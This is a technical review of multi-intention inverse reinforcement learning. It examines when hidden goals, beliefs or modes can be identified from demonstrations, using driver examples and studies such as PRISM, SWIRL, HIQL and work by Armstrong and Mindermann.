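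The equation also assumes that the expert cares about the rewards of its later modes as much as those of its present one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that leaves a water port after drinking and returns when it is thirsty again. If the mouse stays close to the port because it expects to be thirsty, it is acting on the reward of a later mode. An expert could instead foresee the change but judge everything by its present goal, like a driver who tries to avoid situations that would tempt them to give up the search. Modeling this expert would require different equations, in which each mode assigns its own value to what the expert will do in the others.

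### Different intentions with the same policy

If two intentions lead to the same policy, the demonstrations can't show that their rewards differ. Suppose some drivers have reward A from the first table, some have B and some have C, and none expects to switch. They all choose the side street with the same probabilities, so an analyst would find one mode. After the city builds the loop, the three groups behave differently from one another, so the analyst would find three modes. The number of modes an analyst finds can therefore depend on the environment and may not equal the number of goals.

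Timing can sometimes separate two modes with the same policy, as with the patient and impatient stages of a search, but it doesn't show that the modes have different rewards. If the driver doesn't expect to switch, any reward that explains one of the modes also explains the other.

### Matching modes across environments

Using a second environment is harder with hidden modes, because the analyst has to know which mode in one environment corresponds to which mode in the other. With K modes, there are K! ways to match them.

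Suppose drivers don't expect to switch, and the analyst finds these probabilities of choosing the side street:

| | From the main road | From the side street |
|---|---|---|
| Original streets, commuting | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Original streets, searching | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Loop, mode 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loop, mode 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Commuting can be matched with mode 1, which has the same probabilities, or with mode 2, and both matches fit equally well. Under the first, a commuting driver on the main road values turning off 1.39 less than staying, and a searching driver values it 0.69 less. The second swaps the two figures, so the analyst can't tell whether drivers dislike the side street more when commuting or when searching.

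In larger environments, a wrong match often fails because no single reward can explain both policies under it. The driver's two policies have to satisfy only one consistency condition, and both matches happen to meet it. With 80 states and four actions, there are 320 equations for each mode and their rank is at most 159, so the policies must satisfy at least 161 conditions. But if the policies are estimated, even the correct match won't satisfy these conditions exactly, so the analyst has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

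Other information can help match the modes. If a known demonstrator keeps the same type in both environments, their demonstrations link the two sets of labels. A demonstration that passes from one environment into the other can also link them if the mode usually persists across the boundary. If the drivers expect to switch modes, the analyst has to match all the modes before solving for any rewards, because each mode's equation can contain the values of the others.

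## How well do learned modes match real ones in experiments?

Researchers have fitted models with several intentions to the behavior of mice, people and robots, although few of these experts are likely to meet the theorems' conditions exactly. Studies support the fitted modes by showing that they predict new demonstrations, that different methods find similar modes, or that a method recovers the modes of a simulated expert. Only the simulations give direct evidence about identifiability, and only for experts like the simulated one. Prediction cannot distinguish observationally equivalent models, and methods can agree because they share an assumption.

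### From fixed intentions to recurrent networks

In 2011, Babes-Vroman and co-authors alternated between grouping whole demonstrations by intention and inferring a reward for each group. Each intention is therefore a type. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change gradually instead. In their method, DIRL, the reward at step t is a weighted sum of K maps,

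r_t(s) = Σ α_k,t u_k(s),

where u_k gives every state a reward and the weight α_k,t drifts a little at each step. All demonstrations share the same weights, so the method suits experts who follow a common schedule.

Ashwood and colleagues note that doubling a map and halving its weights leaves the reward unchanged. Mixing the maps can also leave it unchanged. If a "water" map and a "home" map fit a mouse's behaviour, their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, fit equally well when the weights are mixed in the same way. DIRL's penalties on large maps and fast-changing weights don't rule this out, because they are the same for every map. So even if the data determine how the total reward changes, they don't show that the mouse has one goal for water and another for home.

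Later methods assume discrete intentions. HIQL, by Zhu and colleagues, uses a Markov chain with constant switching probabilities. SWIRL, by Ke and colleagues, lets these probabilities depend on the state and the reward depend on both the previous and current states. PRISM, which Sheng and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the chain with a recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the demonstration.

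### How PRISM assigns intentions

At each step i, PRISM's network gives every intention k a weight g_i(k), and the weights add up to 1. The E-step combines them with the mode policies to get the probability that intention k was active:

q_i(k) = g_i(k) π_k(a_i|s_i) / Σ g_i(j) π_j(a_i|s_i),

where the sum runs over all intentions j. The M-step then has two parts:

1. It adjusts the network to increase Σ q_i(k) log g_i(k), summed over steps and intentions. Optional penalties discourage weights that change quickly.
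2. For each intention, it finds the reward r_k that maximises Σ q_i(k) log π_k(a_i|s_i), summed over steps. The policy follows the softmax rule, but with Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) max Q_k(s',a').

Because the last formula takes a maximum, the expert plans as if it will always take the best action later, even though its present choice is partly random. It also plans as if its present intention will last forever.

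Sheng and colleagues prove that this split of the M-step is exact, which makes the computation simple but doesn't make the answer unique. The flexible network removes a restriction that helped to identify switching modes. For example, the driver whose modes slow with probabilities 0.1 and 0.7, and who changes mode with probability 0.2 on each block, slows on the next block with a probability between 0.22 and 0.58, whatever the history. A flexible enough network can reproduce all these probabilities with modes that slow with probabilities 0.05 and 0.9, by choosing different weights. A two-mode Markov chain can't do this, because its weights have to follow from the mode policies and one fixed table of transition probabilities.

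### What the likelihoods measure

DIRL, HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM have all been tested on data from Rosenberg et al. (2021), who let ten water-restricted mice explore a dark maze with 127 nodes for seven hours. A port at one node supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. Ke et al. and Sheng et al. each cut the recordings into 238 demonstrations of 500 steps. With three intentions, PRISM's log-likelihood on held-out demonstrations was −0.65 and SWIRL's was −0.73. If these are averages per step, the mouse's actual choice had a typical probability of 52% under PRISM and 48% under SWIRL.

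The two numbers may not be comparable. In the tabular version of PRISM, the network receives both the current state and the current action before it assigns the weights, so the weights can depend on the action the model is supposed to predict.

The driver at the fork turns left half the time at random, so no forecast made before the turn can have an average log-likelihood above log ½, or −0.69. But a network that receives the actual turn as input can put all its weight on the mode that makes that turn more likely. If the modes turn left with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, every turn scores log ¾, or −0.29. If one mode always turns left and the other always turns right, every turn scores 0, the maximum. These scores aren't log-probabilities, because the likelihoods they imply for left and right add up to more than 1. The more extreme modes also score higher, although the two models are observationally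 equivalent.

Sheng and colleagues don't give a formula for their held-out likelihood. If it uses these weights, PRISM's lead over SWIRL could come partly or wholly from having access to the actions it is meant to predict. The smoothness penalties in the maze test limit how closely the weights can follow each action, but the tests on the simulated grid and the robot data had no such penalties. A fair comparison would give the network only the current state and earlier actions.

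### Agreement on the mice

SWIRL and PRISM both find a water-seeking, a home-seeking and an exploring intention in the mice. Ke and colleagues didn't give SWIRL the port's location, but the segments it labelled "water" consistently ended near a visit to the port. This supports the claim that the mice made directed trips to the water. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence for three separate intentions, because Sheng and colleagues chose three for PRISM partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL.

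They also write that DIRL found the same three intentions, but Ashwood and colleagues report only a water map and a home map for the water-restricted mice. HIQL also found two intentions, which Zhu and colleagues called "thirsty" and "tired". DIRL and HIQL used shorter demonstrations that Ashwood and colleagues had first clustered to make them more alike, so the difference in the number of intentions could come from the data preparation, the models or both.

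In a second group of mice, which had no water restriction, HIQL found "exploring" and "tired" intentions but no thirst. This comparison is more informative than agreement between similar models, because the experimenters changed something that should affect the mice's motives. But this group also had no access to the water port, so a model of habits without goals might find the same difference.

Even with the correct modes, SWIRL's rewards for the mice would not be unique. In the exploring mode, Ke and colleagues report a reward of 0.7 for reaching the port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving it. When a reward depends on the present and previous locations, a potential-shaping term, γh(present) − h(previous), can be added without changing the predicted behaviour. If h is 0.3 at the port and zero elsewhere, and γ is close to 1, the three rewards become about 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The same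 behaviour is therefore consistent with a higher reward for reaching the port than for leaving it.

### Simulated experts with known modes

Researchers have tested all four methods on simulated experts in a 5×5 grid. Most of these experts suited the method being introduced.

| Test | How the expert's goal changes | What the method recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Gradually, over 50 steps | Both reward maps and their weights, after adjusting for ambiguities such as scale |
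| Zhu and colleagues | Suddenly, at barriers or at step 8 | The average timing of switches, and the two policies less exactly |
| Ke and colleagues | Usually after reaching water or home | Both rewards, but only with the full model |
| Sheng and colleagues | With a growing chance after each barrier | The general shape of both intentions' values |

The SWIRL test is the most informative of these because it compares how well models recover rewards with how well they predict behaviour. Ke and colleagues generated 200 demonstrations of 500 steps and fitted five models ten times each. All four models with switching predicted held-out behaviour better than the model with a single reward, but only the one with both state-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards recovered the rewards accurately. An analyst who saw only the improvement in prediction could have accepted any of the four. Because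 of the shaping ambiguity, even the successful recovery must depend partly on how the algorithm chooses among rewards that fit equally well.

PRISM's test results are less favourable. Its expert, described earlier, becomes more likely to abandon its goal with each barrier it meets. Sheng and colleagues measured the difference in value between each learned policy and the expert's policy under the true reward.

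For the "abandon" intention, PRISM's average error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for HIQL and about 6.7 for single-reward methods, which ignore switching. PRISM removed only about a sixth of the single-reward methods' error, or about a third when measured from the starting point alone. For the "goal" intention, PRISM's error was 2.40, while a single-reward method had an error of 2.06. This contradicts the statement in the paper's text that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions.

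HIQL's own simulation shows a similar gap between predicting behavior and recovering policies. HIQL's likelihood came close to the true expert's, and its estimate of when the expert gave up matched the truth on average. But with one setting, DIRL recovered the "goal" policy better, with an error of 2.97 compared with 5.58 for HIQL, though it did poorly on the "abandon" policy.

PRISM's third test used BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations by people operating a robot arm remotely. Sheng and colleagues sorted the images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, the segments looked like approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. These names come from looking at the results, since the data contain no intention labels. The test of Discovery of Deep Options on surgeons was stronger in this respect, because it compared the learned boundaries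 with boundaries marked by experts.

### Intentions in public good games

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied HIQL to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public good games. In each round, players receive money and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. The games lasted 7 to 30 rounds. In the fitted model, the action is the player's own contribution and the state is the average contribution of the others, each sorted into five bins.

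The analysis first clusters players whose contributions follow a similar pattern, even if the changes come in different rounds, and then fits two intentions to each cluster. Hausladen and colleagues named the intentions "cooperative" and "defective" after comparing each intention's probability with the players' contributions in plots. They used no outside measure of motive, such as asking players why they contributed. They checked the clusters by repeatedly leaving out 20% of the players, and found very similar clusters each time. This shows that the contribution patterns are stable, but not that two intentions produced them.

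The main new finding is a group of "Switchers", who make up 21.4% of the players. A Switcher's estimated probability of changing intention is between 39% and 48% per round, close to the 50% at which the two policies could not be identified from the demonstrations.

At switching rates of 39% to 48% per round, little evidence remains to distinguish changing intentions from a single policy that often chooses between high and low contributions at random. The two would look almost the same. If switching is equally likely in both directions, the link between neighbouring rounds is only 4% to 22% as strong as it would be if the intention never changed. Between rounds two apart, it is only 0.2% to 5% as strong. The longest games would give the best chance of telling the two explanations apart, but no Switchers appear in them. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that players settle on a strategy as they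 gain experience, but the games also differed in group size and other rules.

### Choosing the number of modes

The public good study also shows how hard it is to choose K. Going from one intention to two raised the test log-likelihood by 0.66, but it also raised the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) by 75, and every further intention raised it again. Since a lower BIC is better, the criterion favours a single intention. Hausladen and colleagues chose two because that step had the largest gain in likelihood and the smallest rise in BIC.

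PRISM's likelihood keeps rising as intentions are added:

| Intentions | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues justify using three intentions for the mice by matching two to visible events, reaching water and returning home, and treating the third as exploration. They also say the likelihood plateaus from four intentions onwards, but it rises by 0.125 between three and six intentions, slightly more than the 0.114 rise between two and three. For the robot, they stopped at four because further intentions produced very short segments that were hard to name.

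If the network can see the present action, extra modes may help only because they give it more ways to match that action. Even if it can't, extra modes can make up for something the model lacks, such as a habit or a longer memory. Held-out likelihood can still indicate the right number of modes when the model is close to the truth. In DIRL's simulation with two maps, it was equally high for two maps and three, so choosing the smallest number that predicts well would have given the correct answer.

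Krishnan and co-authors (2017) automated this kind of choice by using cross-validation to select the number of options in DDCO, an extension of Discovery of Deep Options to continuous robot movements. Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, instead assume infinitely many options, most of them very rare. Their prior works like breaking a stick. The first option takes a random fraction of the stick, the second takes a random fraction of what is left, and so on. With one common setting, the expected shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The data then determine which options get a noticeable share.

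Villecroze and colleagues report that this method performs as well as versions with a carefully tuned K. This shows that it finds enough options for the task, though the demonstrator may have used more or fewer. Zhu and colleagues warn that earlier models of this kind often created redundant modes and switched rapidly between them. Later work addressed this by favouring modes that persist, so here too the number of modes depends partly on what the analyst assumes about switching.

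*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents CoMI-IRL, which also avoids fixing K in advance. It learns which demonstrations are similar, clusters them, and then infers a reward for each cluster. In experiments it recovered clusters and rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, a relative of InfoGAIL, without needing the true K. But it clusters demonstrations by behaviour, and one goal can lead to different behaviour from different starting points, so demonstrations with the same goal may end up in different clusters.

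Zhu and colleagues see choosing K, the number of intentions, by hand as partly an advantage, because it lets researchers decide how finely to divide behaviour. In a task where nine mice had to learn which of two spouts gave water, BIC supported either two or three intentions, and the researchers chose three because these were easier to interpret biologically. Choosing K this way is reasonable for describing behaviour, but it doesn't show how many intentions the mice had.

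### Repeated random starts

Different starting points can reveal rival solutions, but only if the analyst keeps every run that scores about equally well and matches the modes' labels before comparing them. Even if all the runs agree, they may have missed other solutions.

Few of these experiments report whether different random starts lead to the same modes. Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL from ten random starts in their grid and maze tests and kept the run with the highest likelihood on the test set. Choosing the run this way makes the reported score somewhat optimistic, and it is unclear whether the other runs found the same intentions. Hausladen and colleagues also kept the best of ten starts. Sheng and colleagues used three random seeds when varying K, but reported only the likelihoods.

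One of PRISM's results suggests that the fitting can fail badly. When Sheng and colleagues used a Transformer, another type of neural network, for the maze, three intentions gave a likelihood of −0.8707, the same to four decimals as a single intention. A model with three intentions can always reproduce a model with one, so the algorithm apparently made no use of the other two.

EM also converged to some poor solutions in the four-state options example. The ten starts for HIQL and the public good games covered only part of the possible range, because each began with modes that persist with a probability of about 95%. Even if all ten had agreed, a solution with much faster switching could have fitted just as well.

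## Is the hidden variable a goal, a belief, a mistake or missing information?

Even an analyst who has recovered the correct modes still has to work out what they stand for. Suppose a driver makes several trips a day and can take a short road or a long one. On 70% of days the driver takes the long road with probability 0.1 on each trip, and on the other 30% with probability 0.8. If the analyst knows that there are two types of day, three trips a day are enough to make these numbers unique up to relabelling. At least four explanations fit them equally well:

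- On some days the driver wants to enjoy the view from the long road.
- On some days the driver wrongly believes that the short road is closed.
- On some days the driver misjudges distances and thinks the long road is quicker.
- On some days a sign warns of a traffic jam on the short road, and the recording doesn't include the sign.

Under the softmax rule, the short road's value is 2.20 higher than the long road's on ordinary days and 1.39 lower on the others, a shift of 3.58. The view could be worth that much, the jam could lower the short road's value by that much, or the driver could underestimate the short road's value by that much. The false belief is also ambiguous, because only the driver's probability of a closure multiplied by the loss it would cause affects the choice. A 90% belief in a closure that would lower the road's value by 4 has the same effect as a 36% belief in one that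 would lower it by 10.

Experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The table gives the probability that the driver takes the long road on the unusual days after each of three changes. The last column assumes that the driver knows how often jams occur.

| Explanation | Driver hears that the short road is open | Driver learns the true distances | Driver can't see the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
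| View | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False belief | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Misjudged distance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Unrecorded sign | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The right way to help the driver also differs. A navigation system should suggest the long road to a driver who wants the view, but correct a driver who is mistaken about closures or distances.

### When the expert knows something the recording lacks

If the sign explains the modes, the driver has the same goal every day, and the modes reflect what the driver knows. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study what an imitator can learn from such an expert. A context, such as the sign, stays fixed during each demonstration. The expert sees it, but the recording omits it. The imitator can see the context when it acts, but never sees a reward.

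Suppose the recordings show a driver who takes the long road all day on 30% of days and the short road all day on the rest. Two experts could have produced them:

- Expert 1 takes the long road when the sign is on and the short road when it is off. The sign was on for 30% of the recorded days.
- Expert 2 takes the short road when the sign is on and the long road when it is off. The sign was on for 70% of the recorded days.

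An imitator that doesn't know how often the sign was on can't tell the experts apart. If each expert's reward is 1 for each choice that follows its own rule and 0 otherwise, each expert is optimal under its own reward and earns nothing under the other's. An imitator that copies the wrong expert then makes the worst possible choice every day, however often the sign is on in its own environment. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a pair of experts exists whenever the context doesn't affect the transitions and has at least as many values as there are actions.

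The demonstrations already identify the two modes up to relabelling, but even longer ones wouldn't show which mode goes with which state of the sign. Not knowing this can be disastrous for an imitator that has to match each mode to something it sees.

Knowing how often the sign was on would show which expert gave the demonstrations, unless it was on exactly half the time. In that case, both experts fit even if conditions never change. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that an imitator can limit the reward it loses by choosing at random among the policies that fit and keeping that choice for the whole episode. With the two policies here, it would earn half of the best possible reward on average.

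Tennenholtz and colleagues also tested the problem in a simulated recommender system, where 20 hidden features described each user. The imitator learned from 100 demonstrations by an expert that saw all the features. When the mix of users was the same in deployment as in the demonstrations, the imitator scored optimally. As the mix moved towards its mirror image, the score fell until the policy was catastrophic, although the imitator's own measure of success still looked good. They acknowledge that their user distributions may not be realistic.

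Imitation is more reliable if the context affects the transitions but not the reward. The reward then depends only on how often each state and action occurs, so an imitator that matches the expert's frequencies earns as much as the expert. Tennenholtz and colleagues state that such an imitator is optimal, but their proof shows only that it earns as much as the expert did under the recorded conditions. Suppose floods block the short road on half of the recorded days, and the expert then takes the long road and arrives late. In a town without floods, an imitator could match these frequencies by taking the long road and arriving late on half of all days, even though it could always arrive on time.

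### Why an imitator shouldn't learn from its own actions

An imitator may also have to act without seeing the hidden variable. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car that copies them but doesn't have the forecast could treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

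The mistake comes from using a good prediction as a policy. To predict the expert's next action from the history, an observer should weight each mode k by

b(k|h) ∝ w_k × Π P(s'|s,a,k) π_k(a|s),

where the product runs over past steps. The factor π_k(a|s) belongs there because the expert knew the mode when choosing each action. When the imitator is acting, its past actions carry no such knowledge, so it should leave that factor out:

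b(k|h) ∝ w_k × Π P(s'|s,a,k).

The first set of weights gives the "conditional policy" and the second gives the "interventional policy".

Vuorio and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines. One pays out with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator tries the first machine and wins nothing. Under the conditional policy, the probability that this machine is best rises from 20% to 33%, because the imitator's own choice counts as evidence that the machine is best. Under the interventional policy, it falls to 8%.

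Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can identify the interventional policy under two strong assumptions. The hidden variable must stay fixed throughout each demonstration, and every demonstration must include every state and action infinitely often. The imitator can then count transitions and actions separately in each of infinitely many demonstrations. When acting, it averages the policies from these demonstrations, giving more weight to those whose transitions better match its own experience.

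The second assumption fails if the driver always avoids the jammed road, because no demonstration shows what happens on that road during a jam. Vuorio and colleagues therefore also developed a method that lets the imitator explore the environment to learn how the hidden variable affects it. In three simulated control tasks, this method did much better than ordinary copying. In two of the tasks, it matched a method that keeps asking the expert what to do, and it came close in the third.

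The interventional policy can track a jam because jams affect travel times, but it can't track a wish for the view, which affects only the driver's choices. When a mode affects only choices, P(s'|s,a,k) is the same for every k, so the weights stay at w_k. The imitator would then choose like an average of the driver's modes every day.

The analyst can also use this difference to test for a jam without an experiment. On the unusual days, the driver still takes the short road on one trip in five. If those trips take longer than short-road trips on ordinary days, the hidden variable is related to the state of the road.

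### Subgoals as selection variables

Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, use a similar comparison as one of three tests for the causal role of a hidden variable. They distinguish three roles:

- A confounder influences both the state and the action, as the weather might.
- A mediator carries the influence of the state to the action.
- A selection variable is an effect of the state and the action, and the data include only cases where it takes a certain value.

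For example, suppose an analyst sees only trips that ended at a viewpoint. Only some combinations of starting point and turns lead there, so the two will be related in this sample even if drivers chose their turns without regard to where they started. Qiu and colleagues argue that subgoals work the same way, because actions bring about a subgoal and the demonstrations show actions that achieved it.

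Their tests ask whether two variables are still related once a third is known:

1. Given the hidden variable, are the state and the action still related? If so, the hidden variable is a selection variable.
2. Given the present hidden variable, is the present action still related to the previous hidden variable? According to Qiu and colleagues, a positive answer to both this test and the first is necessary and sufficient for selection.
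3. Given the state and the action, is the next state unrelated to the hidden variable? Selection requires this.

The main results assume that the hidden variable has only one of the three roles and keeps it at every step, although an appendix allows several roles at once. They also assume that the independences in the data are exactly those the causal graph implies.

A more serious restriction is that none of the three graphs lets the state influence the action directly, although it does in ordinary mode policies. Suppose a driver who has already decided to enjoy the view takes the long road with probability 0.8 in clear weather and 0.3 in fog, and the recording includes the weather. Given the mode, the state and the action are still related, so the first test classifies the wish for a view as a selection variable, even though the wish came before the choice and influenced it. If the mode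 can switch between junctions, this driver will generally pass the second test too, because the previous mode affects where the driver is now. The driver also passes the third test, because the mode affects the road only through the driver's actions.

In the simulated colour sequences that Qiu and colleagues use to check their theory, the subgoal is also a cause of the action, because the simulation calculates each action as the difference between the state and the subgoal. All three tests still favour selection. They also favour it on 100 simulated drives along two routes, where the p-value for the third test was 0.40 or 0.65, depending on how Qiu and colleagues grouped the time steps. A high p-value means only that the data don't contradict independence.

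The first two tests also can't tell a goal from a false belief or a misjudged distance, since all three can lead to the same mode policies. The third test can help detect the jam.

### Can the tests come before the hidden variable is recovered?

All three tests use the value of the hidden variable at every step. The simulation supplies this value for the colour sequences. With a real expert, the analyst has to recover it first, and the method used to recover it may affect a test's result.

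Suppose a driver redraws the mode at every junction and takes the long road 60% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in fog. Two models fit:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| First mode takes the long road | Always | 80% of the time in clear weather, 50% in fog |
| Second mode takes the long road | Never | 40% of the time in clear weather, 10% in fog |
| Share of the first mode | 60% in clear weather, 30% in fog | 50% in both |

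In model E, the mode determines the action, so the state adds no information about the action and the first test detects no selection. In model F, the action still depends on the weather within each mode, so the test detects selection. The models are observationally equivalent, so we can't tell from the data which result is correct.

If the modes are identifiable, the first test only requires checking whether the recovered mode policies vary with the state. The third test requires a method that allows transitions to differ between modes, because a method that assumes they are equal cannot test whether they differ. Hu and Shum's method allows them to differ, as does Kasahara and Shimotsu's six-step result for types.

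### The smallest number of options

Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of options that can account for every stretch of the demonstrations. Two stretches that show different policies in the same state must belong to different options. This definition therefore distinguishes policies rather than goals. If a driver always wants to arrive quickly, but an unrecorded sign changes which road is best, it takes two options to describe the driver's behavior. Two goals that lead to the same policy require only one option.

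Qiu and colleagues find the subtasks by factorising the recorded states and actions into repeated patterns and a table of when each pattern starts. The method penalises overlapping patterns and frequent starts. It performs best when the analyst supplies the true number of subtasks, though Qiu and colleagues expect an upper limit to work as well.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen where a robot does tasks such as moving a kettle, turning on a burner and opening a cabinet. The robot learned from demonstrations of two sequences of four subtasks, then had to perform new combinations. On both new four-part tasks, the method earned more reward than three others that learn hierarchies from demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues also report success on a five-part task. The learned patterns were useful for new tasks, but the comparison doesn't test whether subgoals are selection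 variables. The methods also differed in other ways, such as whether they learned the subtasks and the policy together.

### Preferences and planning can trade places

The view and the misjudged distance raise a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

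Every reward fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme pairs that fit any driver:

- The driver has no preferences and follows a fixed rule.
- The driver likes each chosen action for its own sake and never looks ahead.
- The driver dislikes each chosen action and always picks the most disliked one.

Observing the expert in more environments doesn't remove the problem. The second environment in the earlier examples helped because the analyst assumed the softmax rule in both, but an unknown planner can respond to each environment in any way. The experiments with the long road also depend on an assumption. They separate a false belief from a wish for the view only if news about a closure changes what the driver believes but not what the driver wants.

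A system that tries to help could therefore do very badly. Its regret is the difference between the reward its policy gets and the reward the best policy would get. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the expert's behavior.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. They argue that this doesn't help:

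1. Anyone who has a pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three extreme pairs, so these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A realistic pair has to describe a person's actual biases as well as their behaviour, so it is likely to be more complex.
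4. Reversing the reward and making the planner reverse it back gives the same policy. A driver who wants to arrive early thus has a mirror image who wants to arrive late but plans in a way that defeats this aim. The two pairs are about equally complex.

The argument isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language. In a language designed to describe the true pair with a single symbol, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. The fourth step is the most convincing, since it only requires that the language can express a minus sign briefly. The third relies on a judgement about how complicated human biases are.

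### Assumptions that separate beliefs from rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that behaviour alone can't justify. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. For instance, an analyst might show the driver a correct map and ask which road they would have preferred. If the driver says the short one, the analyst can call the earlier choice a mistake only by assuming that the later judgement is a better guide to what the driver wants.

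Some researchers build particular errors into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Evans and co-authors that infers preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This can succeed if the list of possible biases is right.

Economists usually assume rational expectations instead, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. If the short road is never closed, an analyst who assumes this has ruled out the false belief and may conclude that the driver values the view at 3.58.

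The opposite approach is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. If an analyst knows that the short road is worth 2.20 more than the long road when open, and that a closure lowers that value by 4, then a driver who takes the long road 80% of the time must think a closure is about 90% likely.

Rawat and Rust give the example of *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, in which Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied whether elite players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. Servers can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the form of players' beliefs is also restricted, their choice of serves reveals how likely they think each serve is to lead to a win. Anderson and colleagues also calculated the best serving strategies and found that most elite servers could significantly raise their chances of winning by using them.

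Even here, the inferred beliefs depend on the assumed planner. If a player has accurate beliefs but fails to work out the best strategy, an analyst who assumes perfect planning will attribute the failure to false beliefs. Known rewards are also less common outside sport. If an ambulance driver on an emergency call takes the longer road, it probably isn't out of preference, but the analyst would still have to choose between a false belief, a misjudged distance and an unrecorded sign.

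### Small errors in the model of behaviour

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, so a driver who makes the same mistake every day looks like one with a strong preference. If a driver takes the long road on 80% of trips because of a misjudged distance, an analyst who uses the rule infers that the long road is worth 1.39 more than the short one. The inferred difference is 4.60 at 99% of trips and 6.91 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% changes the driver's behaviour by less than one percentage point but increases the inferred preference by half.

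Steinhardt and Evans (2017) warn in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the unobserved preferences behind it, for example because it omits the person's biases or some of what they know.

Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an analyst who wrongly assumes the softmax rule can still infer a reward with the correct optimal policies, as long as the expert's most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones. The driver with the misjudged distance doesn't meet this condition, because on the unusual days the most likely road isn't the best one. An error in the assumed discount factor or in the model of the environment can also lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies, even if the expert follows the softmax rule. In *Quantifying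 the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

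## What can be concluded when several explanations remain?

Analysts can seldom narrow an expert's behaviour down to one explanation, but they don't need to if all the remaining explanations lead to the same decision. The table lists four uses of a fitted model, from least to most demanding, with examples from the drivers discussed earlier.

| Use | What the analyst needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
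| Predicting the expert in the same environment | The probability of each action given the history | Models A and B of the fork both predict a left turn half the time |
| Choosing a mode or switching one off | Mode policies that are unique up to relabelling, and a name for each mode | A car that copies only the first mode always turns left under model A, but only 75% of the time under model B |
| Predicting the expert in a changed environment | The reward, except for differences that don't matter in the new environment | Once the side street is a loop, rewards A, B and C predict that the driver will turn off 50%, 30.5% and 60.4% of the time |
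| Acting on the expert's behalf | Also a justified account of the expert's beliefs and errors | A driver who often takes the long road may like the view or misjudge the distance |

A product can move from one row to another. A navigation app only has to predict drivers when it forecasts traffic, but it acts on their behalf when it recommends a route.

### Comparing the data with the task

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether a kind of data is good enough for a task. Let f(r) be the unlimited data that an expert with reward r would produce, and let g(r) be the result the analyst wants to compute. The data are sufficient if, for any two rewards,

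f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

A conclusion can be drawn from the data only if all the rewards that the data can't distinguish give the same result. If they give different results, further processing can't resolve the difference. When the analyst reduces the data to an intermediate quantity, anything calculated from that quantity is at least as ambiguous as the quantity itself.

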